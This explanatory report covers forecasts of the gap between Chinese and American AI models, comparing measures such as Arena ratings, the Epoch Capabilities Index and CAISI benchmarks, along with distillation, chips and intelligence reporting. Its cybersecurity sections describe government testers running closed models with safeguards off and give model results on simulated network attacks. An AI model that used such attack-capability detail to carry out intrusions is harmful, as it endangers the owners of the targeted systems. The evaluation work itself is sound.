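# Forecasting Chinese AI: how the choice of sources shapes estimates, and how openly Chinese and American laboratories release models

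## What is being forecast, and what evidence is there?

Forecasts of Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how capable Chinese companies' models are, usually compared with American ones, and when those models will reach a higher level of ability. These forecasts are relevant to policy. Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

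Informed people also disagree about how large the lead is now, and their 2026 estimates ran from almost nothing to nine months. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University, said the gap had "effectively closed" by March. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, put it at two to three months in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in a state newspaper. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, had measured about eight months in the spring, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the highest figure, "up to nine months", in late November.

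Much of this spread comes from the choice of measure. Stanford relied on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers and which turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model stood at 1,503 and the Chinese company Alibaba's at 1,449, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* chapter. Under the chess formula, a lead of d points gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58 times in 100. This small margin can't be converted into months. CAISI used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and looked up when American models had first reached the same scores. Zhang gave a personal judgement. The nine-month figure in Tom's Hardware is a projection of what tighter controls might do, not a measurement.

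The choice of measure can change which country appears to lead. Stanford HAI found that American and Chinese models had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and December 2025 was American, based on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a single score for each model from many benchmarks.

### Four questions behind one phrase

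People who ask how far behind China is may want the answer to any of these:

- How good are the Chinese models that outsiders can use today?
- How good are the models that Chinese laboratories have built but not released?
- When will China reach some stated capability?
- What do Chinese leaders and laboratories intend to do?

Released models are the easiest to study because anyone can test them, but the results vary with the task. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, ranked first for web-design code by human votes. It solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark on which some American models came close to 90 percent.

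Outside testers cannot reach unreleased models, so a comparison of released models reflects the true distance between laboratories only if both sides wait about equally long before release (their holding time). The measured gap can also depend on which date is used for each model. In Epoch AI's data, the American model o3 has a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. A Chinese model of equal ability released that April would have been level with o3 if measured from o3's release date, but four months behind if measured from its publication date.

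A forecast of when China will reach a capability needs a definition that people can check afterwards. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American frontier "on a major leaderboard". In July, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. On the broader index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, it ranked third that month and ninth by September, according to *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, an Associated Press story in The Korea Times. Whether the prediction has come true depends on which leaderboard counts and how long the model has to stay on top. The problem is worse for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI able to do most human intellectual work,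 because experts dispute what the term means.

Intentions matter because they influence where money and people go, but they are weak evidence of ability. Xi Jinping has pushed for a self-sufficient Chinese AI industry and has also called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Neither shows how good any Chinese model is. Qian thinks Western readers often mistake an ambition in a central policy document for an achievement.

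### Two ways to count the gap

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leading country reached the trailing country's present capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the trailing country will need to reach the leader's present capability. As an invented example, suppose one test measures ability perfectly and the two countries' best models score as follows.

| | January, year 1 | July, year 1 | January, year 2 | October, year 2 |
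|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading country | 100 | 120 | 140 | 170 |
| Trailing country | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 |

In January of year 2, the trailing country scores 120. The leader reached that score the previous July, so the backward-looking gap is six months, which an observer can calculate that day. The forward-looking gap is the time until the trailing country reaches 140, the leader's January score. An observer in January might guess that this will also take six months, assuming the trailing country keeps up the leader's earlier pace. In this example, the trailing country slows down and takes nine months.

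Let L(t) be the leader's level at time t and C(t) the trailing country's. The backward-looking gap b solves L(t − b) = C(t), which contains only past and present values. The forward-looking gap f solves C(t + f) = L(t), which contains a future value of C and is therefore a forecast. When the trailing country reaches L(t), at time t + f, its backward-looking gap is f, so anyone can score the forecast by measuring that gap then.

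CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. That eight-month gap compares models already released, but people often go straight from such a figure to a forecast. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, an executive at the company AiEnsured, told NDTV that what once took ten months now takes four, "and soon there won't be a gap at all". He may be right, but his forecast extends a trend and needs reasons why the trend should continue. The gap in months can also shrink while the difference in ability grows, if the leader speeds up. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the model was six months behind, fewer than its predecessors, and added that "the months are denser now".

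### Open weights, distillation and chips

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text or code. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so others can download it and run it on their own machines, even if the training data and code stay private. Users of a closed model can only send requests to a service that the developer or a partner runs.

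This affects what testers can do. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud chips of its own choosing and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check its set-up. Public access to a closed model comes with the developer's filters in place. CAISI and the British AI Security Institute tested hacking skills for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they ran the closed American models with those safeguards switched off to see the models' full ability.

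The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between Chinese and American models, though writers often equate the two because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. Alibaba, for example, offers its large Qwen 4 model only as a service, while OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Epoch AI has measured both gaps on the ECI. Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones since January 2026. These figures cover different models and periods, so the difference between them does not show that China gained three months.

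Distillation means sending a strong model a great many requests and training another model to produce similar answers, with or without permission from the strong model's developer. AI companies everywhere use the technique, but its unauthorised use is disputed. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in this way, and Beijing rejected the charge. Forecasters have to judge how much of China's progress depends on distillation. If much of it does, better American defences would lengthen the gap, which is part of the reasoning behind the nine-month projection. Distilled models may also do better on tests than on practical tasks. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, compared distillation to teaching pupils to pass exams, though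 she credited much of Kimi K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources.

Chips constrain a developer both when it trains a model and when customers use the model. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4.2 × 10^24 arithmetic operations for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model of November 2025, and about 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, some sixteen times as many, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. Qian points out that a chip shortage also leaves researchers less freedom to try new ideas. After release, every answer takes chip time, and the chips must hold the model's parameters in memory and move them to the processor quickly. Chips differ widely in both memory capacity and bandwidth. Tom's Hardware lists 144 gigabytes of memory and 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for the coming Ascend 950DT from the Chinese maker Huawei. The figures for Nvidia's Rubin R200 are 288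 gigabytes and at least 19 terabytes per second.

American export controls keep the most advanced chips out of China. Chinese companies have partly made up for this by renting computing power in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the US Department of Commerce has since tightened the rules on such rentals. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian disputes the view held by some that this is a decisive advantage, arguing that electricity without advanced chips and memory does not provide usable computing power. That seems right for frontier models.

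### The developers

DeepSeek is a small Chinese company that had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Its inexpensive R1 model upset stock markets in January 2025, and it previewed its V4 model in April 2026. Alibaba, the online retail and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. Its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which the company calls a record for an open-weight model, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu and still often referred to by that name, makes the GLM series. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao models, and Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hy series.

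On the American side, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic makes Claude. In late November 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models on the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, against 47 for the best Chinese entry, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Google sells access to its closed Gemini models and also publishes a smaller open-weight family, Gemma. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known for its open-weight Llama models and has since released newer ones under other names. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. Some reports from 2026 call the company SpaceXAI.

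### Four kinds of evidence

Outsiders learn about Chinese AI mainly from the sources in this table. "Western government and intelligence reporting" here means claims that agencies, officials and legislatures base at least partly on evidence the public cannot inspect.

| Evidence | What it shows directly | What readers must infer | Who produces it, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models | Scores on particular tasks at a known date | Ability at other work, the quality of unreleased models, future progress | Research groups, to track the field; government testers, to compare rivals and find risks; developers, to promote their models |
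| Western government and intelligence reporting | What officials have concluded, and whatever evidence they choose to publish | Whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion, and how much the alleged conduct adds to Chinese capability | Agencies and legislatures, to warn companies and to justify or shape policy |
| Chinese-language documents | Stated aims, rules and technical claims in their original wording | Whether officials and companies act on them, and with what success | Party and state bodies, to direct others; companies, to reach customers and investors |
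| Interviews with Chinese developers | What people close to the work believe and are willing to say | Whether they are candid and typical, and what they know of rival laboratories | Journalists and researchers, to learn what documents leave out; the developers themselves, to explain or promote their work |

CAISI's evaluations belong with the tests in this table because it publishes its scores and describes its method, although it is a government body and keeps some test tasks secret so that developers cannot train on them. A White House plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and NIST, its parent agency, lists advancing American leadership in AI among the aims of its work. Moonshot also has an interest in the results, since it is preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong and gains from looking strong. As thezvi observes, some Americans who announce that China has caught up want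 to argue against regulation at home. A motive does not make a figure wrong, but it is a good reason to check whether a source with a different motive finds the same result.

Selection bias is error that arises when the evidence people see differs systematically from the evidence they do not see. For example, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish in its report on V4, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, put the gap at eight months. Selection bias can also distort arguments about talent. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to research that Qian cites. Stories about well-known researchers who left the United States to lead Chinese laboratories can make such moves seem more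 common than they are. Selection bias can also make Chinese or American laboratories seem less capable, because outsiders who see only released models will underrate a laboratory that withholds its best one.

Circular reporting occurs when several sources appear to confirm one another but repeat a single original claim. Stanford's finding of March 2026 on the model gap reappeared in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) in April, in the Associated Press story in September and in China Daily in October. State of AI also cites it. A reader of all four might count four confirmations of what was a single finding, half a year old by October.

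Reports that repeat a figure can also omit its scope. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Alexander Barry compared models only on cybersecurity tasks, a limit stated in the title. Tom's Hardware then reported the result as a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence".

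## How far behind are Chinese models when outsiders test them?

An analyst needs a history of American scores on the same scale to turn a test score into a backward-looking gap. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI (2026) gave it 151.6 points on the ECI. The first American model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5 points. It came out on 18 November 2025, so the gap is five months.

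The two scores do not match exactly, and scores rarely will, because laboratories release models only every few weeks or months. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0 points, which is slightly closer to Kimi K2.6's score than Gemini 3 Pro's is. An analyst who picked the nearest score would therefore report a gap of more than eight months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the independent analyst scaling01 (2026) prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's best scores and measure the time between the lines. This method uses more of the data but hides sudden changes, so the line would be slow to reflect a new Chinese model that broke with the trend.

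### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks stop being useful within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, because the best models come to solve nearly everything in them. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale, so a model from 2023 can be compared with one from 2026 even if they never took the same test. Its statistical method, item response theory, comes from school examinations, where an examiner who knows how hard each question is can compare two pupils who sat different papers.

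For any model and any benchmark, the expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope determines how fast scores climb as capability rises. Models soon reach the top of a steep benchmark, as Epoch AI explains, while a shallow one can separate models over a wider range of ability.

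C, D and a can't be observed directly, so a program searches for the values that come closest to reproducing all the recorded scores. Only the difference between C and D enters the formula, so adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would not change the predictions. Neither would stretching the whole scale and flattening the slopes to match. Someone therefore has to choose two scores to fix the scale. In the table that Epoch AI published with its comparison of the two countries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 points and GPT-5 exactly 150, both without error ranges, so these two models appear to anchor the scale. An ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

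An example shows how such a difference affects test scores. OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini, at a medium reasoning setting, had an ECI of 142.0 in data from Epoch AI. It scored 78 percent on a mock version of the AIME, a school mathematics competition, and 19 percent on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. Solving the formula for difficulty gives D = C − ln(p/(1 − p))/a, where p is the score. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, a value chosen here only for illustration, the difficulty is 142.0 − 12.7 = 129.3 for the competition and 142.0 + 14.5 = 156.5 for FrontierMath. These difficulties can now be used in the formula to predict what stronger models would score.

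| Benchmark | Difficulty | Model at 142 | Model at 150 | Model at 158 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME | 129.3 | 78% | 89% | 95% |
| FrontierMath | 156.5 | 19% | 34% | 54% |

The models at 150 and 158 ECI points differ by 6 percentage points on the easier test and by about 20 on the harder one. A reader who saw only the first row would think the two models nearly equal.

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to roughly 26 days of progress at the frontier. This works as a rough conversion, but it assumes steady progress.

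### The main estimates

The table lists the main measurements by date. Two of them cover GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model from June 2026, which CAISI evaluates in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Evaluator and date | Models compared | Tasks and method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese against best American models since 2023 | ECI, many benchmarks | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
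| Stanford HAI, March 2026 | Best Chinese against best American model | Human votes on Arena | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI, published by NIST, 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models | Nine benchmarks in five fields, item response theory | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, 29 May 2026 | Best open-weight against best closed models since January 2026 | ECI, many benchmarks | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
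| CAISI, 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against American models | Nine benchmarks in four fields, item response theory | Level with GPT-5.2, about 6 months older |
| UK AISI, July 2026, in NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models | Cybersecurity tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 against American models | Artificial Analysis index; preliminary ECI estimate | About 1.5 months; 4.4 to 5.3 months |

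Epoch AI's seven-month average lag depends partly on whether one uses publication or release dates. Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3 on 25 July 2025, and Epoch AI gives it 145.3 points. The first American model to score higher was o3, which was a little over three months older by release date and seven by publication date.

The figure of four months between open-weight and closed models is harder to reproduce. An eight-point gap would be almost seven months at the usual pace of progress, and the look-up for Kimi K2.6 gave five months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about seven points. How models are matched and which ones are averaged can both change the result, so a forecaster should allow for an error of a month or two from the method alone. The gap also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of visual reasoning about furniture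 assembly on which open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months.

### CAISI's eight months and the objections to them

CAISI used a simpler version of the same statistics for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It gave each task a difficulty δ and each model a capability θ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). The formula has no slope term, so it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well. For the comparison over time, CAISI fitted the formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, some of them older, and weighted the five fields equally.

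Each 400-point lead on the scale used here multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 has 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 times in 100. The gap between these two models varies widely by field. On each of three mathematics tests, they were at most three percentage points apart. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 79 percent and DeepSeek's model 46 percent. On PortBench, where models rewrite software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek's model 44 percent.

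The widest gap was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent and DeepSeek's model solved 32 percent. The other two tests with the widest gaps were PortBench, which is CAISI's own unpublished benchmark, and ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles came from a set that only a few outside parties may have seen. Developers had little opportunity to prepare for these two, and most outsiders cannot repeat them. DeepSeek's own report included none of the three tests, which helps explain why its results looked so much better.

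The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap while the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly steady one, and that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The first objection is stronger because it cites another measurement, but it doesn't undermine the eight-month estimate, which could be correct whether or not the gap is growing. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which limits how far a political agenda could have influenced the results.

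There are also technical reasons for caution, most of which CAISI discloses. Abstract reasoning counted for a fifth of the total, although only one of the nine benchmarks covered it. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on its cybersecurity benchmark from a subset of the tasks. It ran all models with the same agent software, which lets a model use tools, and with a fixed limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads or writes. For reasons like these, its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. Using the same set-up for every model makes the comparison fair, but it may understate the ability of a model that works best with its developer's own tools.

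CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 seems to show China's lag shrinking by two months in about two months. CAISI had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5, released in August 2025, and it matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, released in December. The change in the tests accounts for some of this gain. The July evaluation left out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly, and added a new cybersecurity benchmark. On the eight benchmarks used for both Chinese models, GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by more than three points only once, on a cybersecurity test. An improvement that small would hardly justify moving the match forward by four months if nothing else had changed.

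As with DeepSeek, the developer's own account was more favorable. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released about two months earlier, and Opus 4.8, released about three weeks earlier. CAISI accepted that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding at the time, but on PortBench it scored 42 percent against 61 percent for Opus 4.8.

### Cybersecurity is a separate measurement

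In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 its estimate had been six to ten months. NDTV presented this as a finding about AI in general. *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS that drew on the Financial Times, reported that the institute's test tasks included finding security flaws, analysing encryption and carrying out longer cyberattacks without help.

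CAISI's cybersecurity result for GLM-5.2 fits that range. CAISI found the model about level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older, so GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in CAISI's overall comparison. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, but the results NIST published on 23 July didn't estimate how far it lagged in months. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest American models 28.5.

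That test shows how an average can mislead. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best American models did so in six or seven. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, control over what code the target runs. The strongest American models achieved it on about 20 of 41 tasks. CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the error range is wide. GLM-5.2's score on the benchmark also varied between publications, from 21 percent in CAISI's report of 8 July to 24 percent in the joint assessment two weeks later.

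Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, also concerns cybersecurity. It is at the upper end of UK AISI's range for earlier Chinese models. Because the two organisations used different tasks, this is only weak evidence that the cybersecurity gap has grown since July, and it is no evidence about mathematics or office work.

### Kimi K3: one model, two answers

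Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within days scaling01 had measured how far it was behind the American frontier on two scales. One was the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combined nine evaluations using weights set by Artificial Analysis. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), the model scored 57, comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 came 49 days (1.61 months) after Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 and 37 days (1.22 months) after it launched the higher-scoring Fable 5. Interpolating between the scores gives a lag of 1.48 months, usually rounded to 1.5.

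scaling01 also fitted a curve to each country's best scores over time. The curves were S-shaped, because nobody can score above 100 on the index. Measured between the curves, the gap was 2.9 months, about twice the figure for Kimi K3 alone. The Chinese curve was rising faster and would cross the American one in late 2027.

To estimate Kimi K3's ECI score, scaling01 first predicted it from the Artificial Analysis score, using models that had both scores. This gave 158.3, with an 80 percent confidence range of 154.5 to 162.0. In Epoch AI's first test results, which came later, Kimi K3 did worse on FrontierMath than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Combining Epoch AI's results with some that Moonshot had reported, scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5, with a 90 percent range of 153.9 to 158.2.

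In Epoch AI's May table, this put Kimi K3 just below OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February 2026), which has 155.9 points. scaling01 used GPT-5.3-Codex as the lower match and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March) as the upper one. Those dates are 5.29 and 4.37 months before 16 July. Fitted lines gave a gap of 6.1 months and never crossed.

The score of 155.5 is scaling01's calculation, not an official Epoch AI result, so the answer should be tested against other possible scores. This is easy to do with Epoch AI's May table, by finding the first American model at or above each score.

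| If Kimi K3's ECI is | First American model at that level | Gap at Kimi K3's release |
|---|---|---|
| 153.9, the bottom of the range | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 7.1 months |
| 155.5, the central estimate | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 5.3 months |
| 157.0 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| 158.2, the top of the range | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 2.8 months |

The same look-up works for any official score. Even at the top of the range, the gap is nearly twice what the Artificial Analysis index gave, so uncertainty about the score does not explain the disagreement. The two scales emphasize different skills. Kimi K3 was strong at short coding problems and at tasks for agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps with tools. By scaling01's count, these two kinds of task made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI estimate drew on several tests of mathematics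 and science, where the model was weaker.

scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as the better measure of general capability. That is a reasonable division, although the ECI estimate had weaknesses of its own. It rested on whichever results happened to be available in the first days, and some came from the developer. A company choosing a coding assistant has good reason to prefer the shorter figure. Someone asking when China might build the world's most capable general model should give more weight to the longer one.

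The forecasts are less reliable than the measured gaps. On the ECI, Anthropic's scores were rising by 25 points a year, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. But Anthropic's rate includes an estimated score for Mythos Preview, a model it had given only to selected partners. Without that model the rate is 18, and the seven-point difference adds up in a forecast covering several years.

scaling01 also made a forecast that readers can soon check. It concerns the date when a Chinese model will reach 161 points, the estimated level of Mythos Preview. The national trend pointed to 7 March 2027, with a range from late December 2026 to mid-June, and Moonshot's own trend to 23 December 2026. The central national date implies a forward-looking gap of 11 months, about twice the backward-looking one. Part of that difference arises because the two figures concern different levels of ability.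 The rest reflects how much faster the American frontier had been moving.

### What drives the differences

Developers choose which results to announce. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, and scaling01 found none on cybersecurity or very long documents and little serious mathematics. Even if every score is correct, this selection is weak evidence of overall ability.

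Independent evaluators also have to choose which tests to include and how much each should count, and they can honestly report different gaps depending on those choices. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 2 percentage points on the three mathematics tests, 14 across all nine benchmarks, and 33 on PortBench and the abstract puzzles alone.

Training a model for particular public tests can raise its scores without improving its general ability as much. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says mild forms of this are standard at a remarkable number of laboratories. Many companies buy training data for the benchmarks where they trail. The article adds that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public scores than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because results on indexes such as Artificial Analysis directly affect its share price. American laboratories also tune their models for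 tests, so this distorts the comparison between countries only if one side does it more or gains more from it.

Comparing results on public and unpublished tests gives a rough idea of how much tuning to public tests matters. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 16 behind on the unpublished PortBench. But the tests also involve different tasks, and rewriting a whole program, as PortBench requires, may simply be harder for the Chinese model. Kimi K3, however, did well on a fully private test of office work that Artificial Analysis built with thousands of input files. It rated 1,543 against 1,574 for Fable 5, the only model ahead of it. Under the chess rating formula, Fable 5 would win about 54 times in 100. Moonshot could not have trained on those files, so tuning to public tests cannot fully explain Kimi K3's strong results.

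On the same test, Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. On its broader index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found Kimi K3 cheaper, at an average of $0.94 per task compared with $1.80 for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04. A model can often improve its answers by reasoning at greater length, but this uses more tokens, and a table of scores alone doesn't show the added cost. CAISI's fixed budgets partly address this problem. A developer with few chips may be able to match a rival's best score but not offer that performance to many customers.

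Percentages cause a different confusion, because Arena ratings have an arbitrary zero. Stanford HAI's 2.7 percent is a gap of about 40 points between ratings of about 1,500. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, voters' preferences and predicted win rates would not change, but the gap would fall to 1.6 percent. The percentage also doesn't measure the lag in months. Calculating that would require finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's rating, on a leaderboard where ratings shift as new models and voters arrive.

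### October to December 2026

On 9 October, China Daily reported that the gap between the best Chinese and American models had fallen to around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". The figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, which had put the gap at 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May. The latest drop followed DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September. China Daily did not say which test produced the percentages. It also quoted Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, on continuing weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use.

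Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware described Chinese laboratories as falling behind. Its main evidence was the Artificial Analysis index, on which the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 points, 28 percent below Claude Fable 5.2's 65. This does not show that the gap grew ninefold in the autumn, because the Bloomberg figure may use a different scale and Artificial Analysis had just revised its index. The revision added, among other things, a measure of how often models invent facts, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the additions.

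The revision also means that scores from November can't be compared with those from the summer. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July. By August it scored 60, level with GLM-5.3 and a few points behind the leading closed models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Its successor scored 47 in November on a different set of tests, so the lower score isn't evidence of a decline in what Moonshot can build.

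Timing also explains some of the contrast. A difference in scores shrinks whenever a Chinese laboratory releases a stronger model and grows whenever an American one does. Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 ECI points behind the best American model on the day Moonshot released it. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the difference grew to 7.8 points. The backward-looking gap hardly moved, because the new release did not change when an American model had first passed Kimi K2.6. For the same reason, Tom's Hardware was too quick to infer from the release of Fable 5.2 that the six to seven months measured for GLM-5.3 had probably grown. Fable 5.2 raised the level that Chinese laboratories have to reach, which may lengthen the forward-looking gap.

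The nine-month figure in the Tom's Hardware headline comes from a conditional forecast rather than from either score. The article started from a September estimate by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. It said the gap would grow to "an estimated nine months" if obstacles to distillation slowed Chinese development further. It gave no calculation for the increase from six months to nine, and readers can test the figure only if that slowdown happens.

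China Daily's percentage describes a difference in scores after a Chinese release, while the nine-month projection describes a possible future delay, so the two cannot contradict each other. Estimates of the lag based on measurements in the second half of 2026 mostly fall between three and seven months, except for Kimi K3's result on the Artificial Analysis index. Qian also observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones. A comparable estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro would require the date when an American model first passed 47 on the revised index.

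## What does Western intelligence and government reporting add?

Testing Kimi K3 can show what the finished model can do, but not which chips Moonshot trained it on, where those chips were, or whose answers went into the training data. Governments can sometimes find out, because they can intercept messages, recruit informants and demand records from American companies that sell chips. American AI developers can also examine the traffic on their own servers.

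This evidence is valuable to forecasters because much of it concerns inputs. The chips a laboratory can get this winter limit what it can train by next summer, whereas benchmark scores describe models that already exist. Some of the evidence also concerns military and police use, which capability tests don't cover. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes a user who asked Kimi whether a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Anthropic judged the user likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military. It alleges that Moonshot had secretly forwarded the request to Claude, which allowed Anthropic to read it.

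### From formal assessments to leaks

Claims of this sort differ a great deal in what supports them and in how far outsiders can check them.

| Kind of claim | What usually supports it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Formal intelligence assessment | Secret and public sources that analysts from several agencies have weighed together | Readers see the judgement and a confidence level, but rarely the sources |
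| Agency advisory | Findings that agencies publish so that companies can defend themselves | It describes conduct, and any effect on Chinese capability is an inference |
| Congressional report | Hearings, company documents, press reports | Much of it may repeat other people's claims |
| Official's remark | A briefing the public has not seen | Ranges and definitions easily get lost |
| Leak | One or two people inside a company or agency | Their motives, and how much they could see |
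| Company accusation | The company's own logs | The company chooses what to publish |

In their March 2025 Annual Threat Assessment, US intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. This formal assessment concerns China's aims, and forecasters cannot convert it into an estimate of the gap in months between Chinese and American AI.

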